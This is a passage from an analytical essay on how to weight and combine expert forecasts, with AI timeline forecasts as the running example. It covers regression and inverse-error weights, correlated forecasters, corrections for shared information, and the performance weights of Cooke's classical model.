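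Elliott and Liao also tested estimated weights on real forecasts of American economic growth, from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters that began in 1968. They took every set of three people who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. The estimated optimal weights always did at least as well as equal weights on the data used to fit them, as they must, but equal weights did better on new data in about half of the triplets. The same people appear in many triplets (36 forecasters are enough to form that many), so this is much weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone estimating weights from four questions, since each of these triplets had more than 40.

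To see how large the gain usually is, Elliott and Liao drew random sets of error correlations for equally accurate forecasters. They excluded negative correlations and any set that made an optimal weight negative. In most of the remaining sets, knowing the optimal weights would have reduced the squared error by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past questions, nearly all the gains were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights, and with 200 questions about 90% still were. When negative weights were allowed, the gains were larger and estimated weights often beat equal weights, but those simulations also used 100 past questions.

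### What a common error does

Now suppose unforeseeable events add a shared error with a variance of 3 to both forecasts in the example. Their total error variances become 4 and 5, but the optimal weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3.

| | No common error | Common error with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.750 | 3.750 |
| Optimal weights | 0.667 | 3.667 |
| Gain from optimal weights | 12.5% | 2.3% |
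| Questions needed to break even | 8 | 44 |

The optimal weights reduce the squared error by 0.083 in both columns. But with the common error, each outcome gives less information about which forecaster should get more weight, so estimating the weights equally precisely takes 44 questions instead of eight.

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proved that an error shared by all the forecasters doesn't change the optimal weights but reduces the relative gain from using them, unless that gain is already zero. His simulation had one good forecaster, whose own errors had a variance of 1, and two worse ones with variances of 5. The optimal weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. He first estimated them from 40 observations, then added each new outcome as it arrived.

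When the common error's standard deviation was 1, equal weights had a squared error 26% higher than the estimated weights did. The gap fell to 8% at a standard deviation of 2 and 2% at 3. At 4, equal weights had a slightly lower error, even though the estimated weights were right on average. In 36% of those runs, a statistical test still rejected the hypothesis that equal weights were optimal. Evidence that forecasters deserve different weights is therefore not enough to show that using different weights will help.

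For AI timelines, the common error could be large, since a future breakthrough or a halt in chip production would surprise nearly everyone.

### How much better a forecaster must be

The true gain from optimal weights is unknown, and the gain measured on past questions overstates it. Suppose five equally accurate forecasters with independent errors have answered 38 questions. Equal weights are optimal, but the regression weights that best fit those 38 outcomes will look about 12% better in hindsight. At the break-even point, where the true gain is 10.5%, the apparent gain will typically be about 24%.

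Soule describes a 1990 proposal by Schmittlein and colleagues to choose between equal and estimated weights using Akaike's information criterion, which penalizes a method for each number it estimates. With five forecasts, the criterion selected the most accurate method in 66% of cases, but the resulting combined forecasts did not beat the simple average overall.

Soule instead asks how much more skilled a forecaster must be before unequal weights are worth using. He defines skill as one over the error variance, and a forecaster's skill ratio as their skill divided by the average skill of the others. The critical skill ratio is the ratio at which an estimated inverse-error weight has a chosen probability of being closer to the optimal weight than the equal weight is. For two forecasters with uncorrelated, normally distributed errors, this definition gives the following ratios:

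| Past questions | 50% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

After ten questions, we can be 90% confident that the estimated weight is an improvement only if the worse forecaster's error variance is at least about 2.4 times the better one's, which means a typical error about 55% larger. After twenty questions, the typical error still has to be about 40% larger.

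These are the true ratios, which users can only estimate. When Soule tested the 90% rule in simulations with 20 past questions, it selected unequal weights in 43% of cases, and they were better in 82% of those. When it selected equal weights, they were better only about half the time, so the rule is cautious and misses some of the gains from unequal weights.

### Schemes that need a shorter record

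A common error harms inverse-error weights much less than regression weights. Both forecasters meet the same surprises, so much of the luck cancels when the user compares their records. With the common error of variance 3, inverse-error weights break even at about nine questions instead of 44, according to a large-sample approximation. But their potential gain is smaller. Even with unlimited questions, they would settle at 0.56 and 0.44 and beat equal weights by only about 1.2%.

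In Soule's simulations with independent forecasters, inverse-error weights also began to beat equal weights after fewer than ten past questions. With ten forecasters, equal weights reduced the average forecaster's absolute error by 67.1%. Inverse-error weights reduced it by 63.3% after four past questions, 68.4% after eight and 71.0% after twenty. The conditions favoured inverse-error weights, because in half of the simulated groups the worst forecaster's error variance could be up to thirty times the best one's.

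Another option is to give equal weights to a subset of the forecasters and ignore the rest. Elliott and Liao show that, under their restrictions, equal weights lose most when some forecasters are independent and the others nearly repeat one another. The best weights then ignore the near-copies. They propose trying every subset and keeping the one whose simple average fits past outcomes best. These are their simulated squared errors for five equally accurate forecasters with 100 past questions:

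| Scheme | Two independent forecasters, three near-copies | Random correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, if known | 1.500 | 1.463 |
| Optimal weights, estimated | 1.563 | 1.525 |
| Best-fitting subset | 1.522 | 1.513 |
| Equal weights | 1.655 | 1.487 |
| Inverse-error weights | 1.655 | 1.488 |
| Rank-based weights | 1.678 | 1.542 |

Choosing a subset works well when some forecasters are near-copies of others and can be dropped, but otherwise it does slightly worse than equal weights. Inverse-error weights are nearly equal in both columns because the forecasters are equally accurate. Rank-based weights do worst because ranking gives some forecasters more weight than others despite their equal accuracy.

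Soule's preferred scheme estimates each forecaster's error variance but assumes a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, so five forecasters require five estimates instead of 15. It beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin on economic forecasts from 15 countries and on a separate set of experimental estimates, in some tests with only eight past questions. In seven series with long records, however, it was closer to the outcome than equal weights only 53% of the time. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (2024) adds a formula for the best common correlation and ways to estimate it, and again finds that assuming a common correlation outperforms the alternatives when data are limited.

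Users can also reduce *m* by grouping similar forecasters, averaging within each group and estimating weights only for the groups. Genre and colleagues tried this in a 2013 study of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, using at most 52 rounds from 1999 to 2011. By Elliott and Liao's rule, weighting ten forecasters separately would need a gain of at least 17%, while weighting three groups would need only 4%. Soule reports that regression weights on three groups beat the simple average for forecasts one year ahead, but not two years ahead.

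The other results were similarly mixed. A method that extracted the main patterns from the forecasts beat the simple average for inflation, but not for growth or unemployment, and even its inflation forecasts were less accurate than a naive rule. Genre and colleagues found no scheme that was better overall, and preferred the simple average. Qian and colleagues add that the improvements became doubtful once the data included the financial crisis. Radchenko and colleagues' later gains on the same bank's survey suggest that a good scheme may exist, but someone would have had to know in advance which one to choose.

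### The threshold for AI forecasters

If all the tournament's questions count, giving five forecasters a track record of 38 questions, regression weights are worth using only if the true gain from weighting exceeds 10.5%. That threshold rises above 100% if only the four AI outcomes count.

| Forecasters or groups | 38 questions | 38 questions, stricter formula | 4 questions | 4 questions, stricter formula |
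|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 12.1% | 100% | No finite gain is enough |
| 10 | 24% | 32% | 225% | No finite gain is enough |

A gain of 10.5% requires larger differences in skill than one might expect. Suppose one of five forecasters has an error variance of 1, the other four have 2, and their errors are uncorrelated. Knowing the optimal weights would give a gain of 8%, so estimating them would take 50 questions. If all five also shared an error of variance 3, the gain would be 0.8% and estimating the weights would take 500 questions. If the other four had error variances of 4 instead of 2, it would take 12 questions without the shared error and 78 with it.

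The gain from weighting can also be very small. In the 500-question case, suppose the typical error with equal weights is ten years. The optimal weights, if known, would reduce it by about two weeks, and inverse-error weights would reduce it by about one week. If the other four forecasters had variances of 4, the optimal weights would reduce it by about three months.

Weighting AI experts against superforecasters is the easiest case because only one weight has to be estimated. On the four AI outcomes, the superforecasters' average Brier score was about 1.4 times the experts'. Even if that ratio were exactly right and the two groups' errors were unrelated, the optimal weights would improve on equal weights by only 2.9%, and it would take about 35 questions to estimate them well enough to benefit. After four questions, regression weights would be justified only if one group's error variance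 were at least 2.6 times the other's, or 3.7 times by the stricter formula. The two groups' errors were in fact related, since both missed all four outcomes in the same direction.

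## Shared information: detecting it and not counting it twice

The errors of experts and superforecasters were correlated, so consulting both groups provided less information than consulting two groups with unrelated errors would have. The loss depends on the strength of the correlation and can be large.

### How many forecasters ten forecasters are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often a very small number. Take *k* unbiased forecasters who each have an error variance of σ², with a correlation of *r* between the errors of every pair. Their average has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. The average of *n* equally accurate but independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives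 the effective number of forecasters:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.25 |

The effective number of forecasters never exceeds 1/*r*, however many there are. If each forecaster has a typical error of 10 years and the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to 8 years, and averaging a million reduces it to 7.7 years.

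Real forecasters are not all equally accurate or equally correlated. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that the formula still gives the average result over all groups of a given size, as long as σ² is the average error variance and *r* is the average covariance divided by σ². They applied it to the quarterly survey of American forecasters that Elliott and Liao used. The correlation was 0.80–0.84 for economic growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead people were forecasting. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. At these correlations, they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.5 to 1.7 of inflation. Adding an eleventh forecaster improves the average by less than 2% as much as adding a second.

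High correlations are common in other fields too. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76–0.79 in medicine, 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. The lowest figure they cite is 0.60, among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who estimated how many pages it sold each year. Even at that correlation, the 13 would count as only 1.6 independent forecasters.

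These figures need some care because the formula requires the correlation between people's errors, whereas Broomell and Budescu mostly analyse the correlation between people's judgements. Any two people who are usually right will have fairly highly correlated judgements. But in their worked examples, accuracy alone never raised the correlation above 0.5. Most of the remaining correlation came from experts using the same or similar evidence.

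Broomell and Budescu tested this on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who judged the value of unnamed professional players from their statistics. The average correlation between two people's judgements was 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most closely related to one another, and 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least related. They also simulated experts who weighted the same eight pieces of evidence by different rules, and the differences in weighting had little effect on how much the experts agreed. Two AI forecasters who disagree about whether revenue or test scores matter more can therefore still make much the same errors.

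We can't yet measure how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI are, because AGI hasn't arrived. We can't infer the correlation from their disagreement either, because the variance of their forecasts around the group's average is σ²(1 − *r*), and nobody knows σ, the forecasters' typical error. If forecasts typically differ from the group's average by eight years, the correlation is 0.36 if the typical error is ten years, but 0.84 if it is twenty. If AI forecasters are about as correlated as the economists, ten of them count as 1.2 to 1.6 independent forecasters. They disagree more about AGI than economists do about next quarter's growth, so this range may be too low, but an effective number near ten is very implausible.

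### Good records and copied forecasts

Performance weights that ignore correlations can make the double counting worse. Suppose forecasters A and B both repeat one published estimate with an error variance of 0.8, while C has independent evidence with an error variance of 1, and the record is long enough to measure both variances exactly.

| Weights | Weight on the estimate A and B share | Error variance of the combination |
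|---|---|---|
| Inverse-error | 0.71 | 0.490 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.467 |
| One vote per signal | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| Optimal | 0.56 | 0.444 |

Inverse-error weights do worst because A and B each get credit for the accuracy of the same estimate. With five copies instead of two, the error variance rises to 0.61 with inverse-error weights and 0.58 with equal weights, but stays at 0.45 with one vote per signal.

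Inverse-error weights do help if C is more accurate. Swapping the two variances gives an error variance of 0.533 with equal weights and 0.497 with inverse-error weights. But when the copied estimate is more accurate, inverse-error weights beat equal weights only if its error variance is less than about 30% of C's. The problem is that the formula is applied to three forecasts when there are only two signals. Weighting the two signals by inverse error, and then splitting the first signal's weight between A and B, gives the optimal error variance of 0.444.

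Double counting is a practical worry when AI forecasters are weighted by their records. After a surprise such as the 2025 Olympiad medal, everyone who had relied on the same bullish analysis would gain weight at once, and the analysis would gain weight through each of them.

### What everyone knows and what one person knows

Forecasters usually share only part of their evidence. For example, Ann and Ben might both start from 2050 as the date of AGI, then read the same report, which moves each of their forecasts ten years earlier. Ann also has private evidence that moves hers another four years earlier, and Ben has different private evidence that moves his another two. Ann says 2036, Ben says 2038, and their average is 2037. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would say 2034, if the pieces are independent and Ann and Ben have interpreted them correctly.

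The average contains the full ten-year effect of the report but only half of each private effect. With ten forecasters, it would contain a tenth of each private effect. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) shows that equal weights give exactly the right weight to evidence that everyone has and too little to everything else. People often say that this counts the shared evidence too many times, but shared evidence gets too much weight only relative to private evidence, which is how *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) describes it. Each forecast is a single number, so any weight on Ann's forecast applies to both its shared and private parts. With calibrated forecasters, the best linear formula therefore uses weights that add up to more than 1, giving the shared part too much weight in order to include more of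 the private parts.

So averaging works well when nearly all the evidence is shared and good. Satopää gives this as the reason for Galton's result at the ox-weighing competition, where everyone could look at the same ox. By contrast, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of world events called for much more specialised knowledge, and extremizing the average forecasts made them considerably more accurate.

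Forecasting AI timelines looks more like guessing the ox's weight in one respect. Most forecasters are examining the same test results and company figures, so averaging their forecasts may lose little private evidence. But people could see how large the ox was, whereas the public evidence about AGI could mislead forecasters by decades, and averaging would leave almost all of that error in place.

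### Asking forecasters about each other

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2050 but the public evidence points to 2040. Each forecaster also has private evidence that points to 2050 on average, and gives the public evidence a weight of 0.7 and the private evidence a weight of 0.3. As more forecasters join, their average approaches 0.7 × 2040 + 0.3 × 2050 = 2043 rather than 2050.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a correction for shared information that needs no track record. They ask each forecaster for their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. A forecaster's best guess at another person's private evidence is the forecaster's own estimate, so in this example the guesses average 0.7 × 2040 + 0.3 × 2043 = 2040.9, which is 2.1 years earlier than the average estimate. The private evidence must therefore suggest a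 later date than the public evidence, so the combined forecast should also move later, an adjustment Palley and Soll call pivoting.

If *f* is the average estimate and *g* the average guess, a full correction is *f* + (*f* − *g*)/0.3, which gives exactly 2050. In practice, nobody knows the 0.3. Palley and Soll's cautious version, 2*f* − *g*, gives 2045.1. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends 3*f* − 2*g*, which gives 2047.2. The paper proves that, under this model and with a large crowd, this is the largest correction of its kind whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the simple average.

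Rilling tested these formulas on twelve sets of experimental data, and 3*f* − 2*g* beat the simple average in all of them. These are the typical errors in five of the twelve, each in its own units:

| Task | Simple average | 2*f* − *g* | 3*f* − 2*g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Bias of a coin, with some people better informed | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
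| College basketball, last 16 teams | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| College basketball, first 64 teams | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The basketball games were the only real future events among the twelve, and the gains there were just 3% and 1%. This suggests that the gains may also be small for AGI forecasts, though the basketball gains may have been small because the fans had little private information.

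Palley and Satopää use the same two answers to calculate a separate weight for each person, again without using past questions. Their method also beat the simple average in all twelve of Rilling's comparisons. Performance weights that need no track record would be ideal for AI timelines, but the forecasters have not answered the second question.

People who publish a timeline give their own dates and have almost never been asked to guess the average of everyone else's. Asking them now would be too late, because anyone can look up the published forecasts. If every guess equals the actual average, then *f* − *g* is zero and every pivot returns the simple average. The crowds in these experiments were also large, at 46 to 165 people, and with six forecasters a single odd guess could determine the correction.

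A new panel could ask its members both questions before showing them any results. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements on questions that nobody can score objectively. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for their long-run questions, so some suitable answers may already exist. But they used it to reward careful thinking, and paying people to predict the consensus could tempt them to keep their own forecasts close to it.

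### Signs of sharing among AI timelines

If we have neither measured errors nor forecasters' guesses about others' forecasts, the evidence that they share information has to come from what they cite and when they change their minds. Some forecasts are inputs to others. In Epoch AI's review, for example, Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of the Biological Anchors model, Karnofsky drew on several of the listed models, and Samotsvety had shifted towards models that use detailed data on computing and algorithms.

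Forecasters also often revise their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the changing medians of 15 forecasters, including individual researchers, heads of AI companies and the Metaculus community. Most medians moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, while those of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, moved later. Then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, including FutureSearch's author, who links this last change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

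The chart somewhat exaggerates the pattern. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time, which makes the updates look more simultaneous than they were, and included some people whose definitions were only roughly alike. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together, so their two updates are hardly separate observations. Still, if the forecasters had relied on unrelated evidence, at least a few of the updates in early 2026 would probably have gone the other way.

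The clearest case of shared information came in November 2026. In the AI Futures Project's update, all six authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic as the biggest influence on the change. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

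The update contains six quantitative approaches, and most of them agree on 2027.

| Approach | What it relies on | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement, extrapolated in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
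| Uplift per point on an index of AI capabilities | The index, with or without the self-reports | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The assumption that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that fit METR's estimate | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last approach is built to match METR's number, the automation levels describe the company that METR's number is about, and the self-reports appear in two rows. Combining the six approaches, or the six authors, as separate forecasts would count the same few figures from one company several times.

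### When moving together is good news

However, if strong evidence appears, competent forecasters should all move in the same direction, and one who stayed put would be stubborn rather than independent. METR had unusual access to what was happening inside Anthropic, so it would be silly to ignore its report just to stay uncorrelated with other forecasters.

Whether everyone's use of the same report improves their average depends on what they knew before. Take ten forecasters with a typical error of ten years each, and a report with an independent error of five years. Each forecaster should now give the report 80% of the weight and their own earlier view 20%, which reduces their individual error to 4.5 years. These are the typical errors, in years, of the group's average:

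| | Earlier errors independent | Earlier errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| After everyone has updated | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Original average combined once with the report | 2.7 | 4.1 |

In the first column, every forecaster becomes more accurate but the average becomes less accurate, because the report's error replaces ten independent errors that used to cancel. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports a similar effect in experiments on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Restricting the information users could see made the consensus more accurate. Estimize has hidden other users' forecasts since November 2015.

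The second column is much closer to the situation of AI forecasters. Their errors were already correlated, so they had little independence to lose, and a good report makes their average much more accurate. In this example, the report does more good than harm even if the correlation is just 0.07. So the reply is largely right about accuracy, and the shared move in November 2026 may well have improved the forecasts.

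The new agreement is not extra confirmation, though. In the second column, the forecasters typically differ from their average by 7.1 years before the report and by 1.4 years afterwards. Someone who judged the average's accuracy by this disagreement would now expect it to be off by no more than about a year and a half, but its typical error is 4.3 years.

A long run of updates in one direction would be more worrying. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, because if they could, they should have updated already. Timelines moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, which looks more like a response to news than the slow correction of a shared bias. But many of the same forecasters took part in the reversals, as you would expect if they were reading the same news.

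### Grouping the forecasts

Nobody can estimate the correlations between these forecasters' errors, but an analyst can often find out where their forecasts came from. An analyst can start by recording who made each forecast, what data and models they relied on, which other forecasts they consulted and when they last updated it. Forecasts that share a main input, such as METR's estimate or the Biological Anchors model, go into one group, as do forecasts by the same people under different names. Almost every recent forecast uses some public test scores, so forecasts need a more specific connection than that to be grouped, or nearly all of them would end up in one group.

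The next check is how the forecasts changed after the same piece of news. If two forecasters moved by similar amounts within weeks of METR's report and both cited it, they probably belong in the same group even if their methods look different. A forecast that didn't move may be independent, or it may be old. The 2023 survey of AI researchers can't reflect news from 2026, but its respondents would have seen much of the same news as other forecasters if Grace and colleagues had surveyed them again.

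Even incentives to share their best arguments didn't bring the 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters materially closer together, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The two groups evidently interpreted the evidence differently, so it makes sense to give them separate votes. However, their common misses show that the two votes aren't independent.

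The next step is to average the forecasts within each group and give every group one vote. This gives large groups slightly too little weight. If the groups are independent of each other and all forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight for a group is proportional to its effective number. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors should together get 1.4 votes if a lone forecaster gets one. That is much closer to one vote than to the three they would get if counted separately.

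Grouping forecasters who are independent also makes the combined forecast worse. With three equally accurate forecasters, grouping two of them improves the combination only if the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.43, assuming the third's errors are uncorrelated with both. If the third's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs, the threshold rises to 0.71. A group is therefore justified only if its members have much more in common with one another than with the other forecasters.

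There is some evidence that accounting for dependence between experts is worthwhile. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined every study in a large database of expert panels at Delft University of Technology and found that, where experts' judgements were correlated, methods that accounted for this produced better forecasts. However, those panels had answered questions with known answers, so Wilson could estimate the correlations instead of guessing them from lists of sources.

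The groups are a matter of judgement, so the last step is to try other plausible groupings. In an invented example, six forecasts of the chance of AGI by 2035 are 70%, 65% and 60% from three researchers who rely on the same report, 50% and 45% from two forecasting platforms, and 25% from a survey.

| Grouping | Combined chance by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Six separate votes | 52.5% |
| Researchers together, platforms separate | 46% |
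| Researchers together, platforms together | 46% |
| Researchers and platforms all together | 41.5% |

Counting the platforms as one vote or two makes almost no difference here. Whether their users were mostly following the researchers matters much more and is worth investigating, for instance by checking whether the platforms' medians jumped after the report came out. If the answer remains unclear, the result is best reported as a range from about 41% to 46%.

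Anyone who can add a forecaster should also look outside the existing groups, even if that means accepting someone less accurate. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 analysis by Robin Hogarth in which adding experts who lowered a group's average correlation helped more than adding the most accurate ones. For example, if two forecasters have error variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.90. Adding a third with the same variance and correlation reduces it to 0.87, while adding an independent forecaster with twice the error variance reduces it to 0.62, even with equal weights.

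## What happened when small groups were weighted by performance

Small panels have often done better with performance weights than with equal weights, sometimes with weights based on only ten scored questions. Most of the evidence comes from the classical model, a method for combining experts' judgements that the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in 1988. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and ice-sheet melting.

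### How the classical model sets weights

A study begins with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how much the ice sheets will add to sea level. The organisers then add calibration questions, usually about ten, from the same field. They know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. In one study of food safety, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

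For every question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest point, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest point. Statistical accuracy measures how well the actual results fit this pattern. With *N* questions, let *s*ₖ be the share of true values in interval *k* and *p*ₖ the share there should be. The mismatch is

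2*N* Σ *s*ₖ log(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

The expert's score, *C*, is the approximate probability that someone with perfect calibration would show at least this much mismatch by luck.

Informativeness, *I*, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution that covers everyone's answers. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight in the linear pool is then

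*w* ∝ *C* × *I* if *C* is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *α* is the cut-off. Suppose Ann and Ben answer ten calibration questions, and Ben's ranges are about half as wide as Ann's.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

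Ben's narrow ranges hardly help him, because half the true values fell outside them. This is typical, since informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude.

Analysts often choose the cut-off that maximizes the product of the pooled forecast's accuracy and informativeness. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The classical model therefore often comes close to picking the best expert.

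### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model on other questions by removing one calibration question at a time, computing the weights from the rest and using them to predict the missing answer. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, preferred to set the weights on half the questions and test them on the other half.

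Later tests used more studies and more ways of dividing the questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews these tests, including those by Lin and Cheng and by Eggstaff and colleagues, and adds its own. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extends the work to 49 studies with 530 experts.

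| Test | How it divided the questions | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One removed at a time | In 9 of 14 studies |
| Lin and Cheng | One removed at a time | No significant difference over 40 studies |
| Cooke | Two halves | In 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | In 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | In 26 of 33 studies |
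| Cooke and colleagues | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | In 42 of 49 studies |

The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so these results overlap. Still, if the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result of 42 or more out of 49 would happen by chance about once in five million times.

Cooke argues that Clemen's method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weight and their combined chance of tails is 50%. If we remove one of the tails and predict it from the other nine tosses, the first expert's weight rises to 80% and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing any other toss also lowers the combined chance of the result being predicted.

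The example depends on an exactly even split of heads and tails. If the tosses are independent and the score adds up over them, removing one toss at a time gives the right answer on average across all possible sequences. The example still shows how far one result can move weights based on a short record. In a 2018 ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1.

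The improvement also depends on the measure. On new questions, performance weights had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. They scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower and the tests, like the model itself, multiply accuracy by informativeness. Their combined score was typically 1.6 times that of equal weights. Among Colson and Cooke's studies, this ratio ranged from 7.5 for a panel on flight crew errors to 0.44 for one on surgical procedures.

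For single-number predictions, Cooke and colleagues report that the average of the experts' medians was typically 65% further from the truth than the performance-weighted median. Most of that difference came from pooling the experts' whole distributions before taking the median, which helped even with equal weights. Compared with an equally weighted pool, performance weights made the typical error only about 12% smaller, and that was on the questions used to set the weights. On new questions, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

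### Luck, honesty and other objections

An expert's good score may be luck, which is one reason to doubt these results. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, a real panel should look like a shuffled one. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

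The differences between experts were also very large. Only 140 of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the study. The rest were so badly calibrated that bad luck is unlikely to explain their results. This helps explain why about ten questions could be enough, even though Cooke concedes that ten reveal only large differences.

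Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. The cut-off helps make honesty the best long-run strategy, but the model scores a whole set of answers rather than each answer separately. Cooke defends scoring the whole set with an example of two imaginary weather forecasters, who both use probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the probability is above 50%, it always does. A standard score that is added up over the days, closely related to the Brier score, gives the second forecaster 0.835 and the perfectly calibrated one only 0.665, where higher is better.

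Cooke considers this absurd because the second forecaster's probabilities are wildly wrong. But that forecaster also separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, which most people would find more useful. Similarly, someone forecasting AI timelines who was always on the right side of 50% but much too cautious could have an excellent Brier score but get almost no weight in the classical model.

In 2015 Bolger and Rowe published another critical evaluation of the model. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they had not used the public data on expert performance. Those data are the best evidence for the model, but nearly all of them concern calibration questions, because the answers to the questions that the panels were set up to address seldom become known in time for scoring.

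### What the calibration questions have that AI timelines lack

Organisers choose calibration questions that resemble the questions of interest. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, agreeing on these questions took longer than writing them. All the experts answer the same questions at about the same time, giving ranges as well as best guesses. AI forecasters, by contrast, have mostly chosen their own questions and answered them on different dates and platforms.

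A panel on AI timelines could fix much of this. Its organisers could ask every member for 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of test results that companies have measured but not yet published, or of how long past technologies took to spread. Because the answers already exist, the organisers could score the estimates within weeks instead of waiting until 2030. It would be harder to find questions that resemble the arrival of AGI, and someone who is well calibrated about test scores may still be overconfident about AGI.

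The questions would also have to be independent, because the formula for statistical accuracy assumes they are. Suppose four AI test scores were above a forecaster's 95% point, all because language models improved faster than expected. The forecaster's statistical accuracy would be about 0.00003 if these counted as four questions, but 0.11 if they counted as one. A cut-off of 0.05 would therefore remove the forecaster only if the scores were counted separately.

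### COVID-19 forecasts and the changing best forecaster

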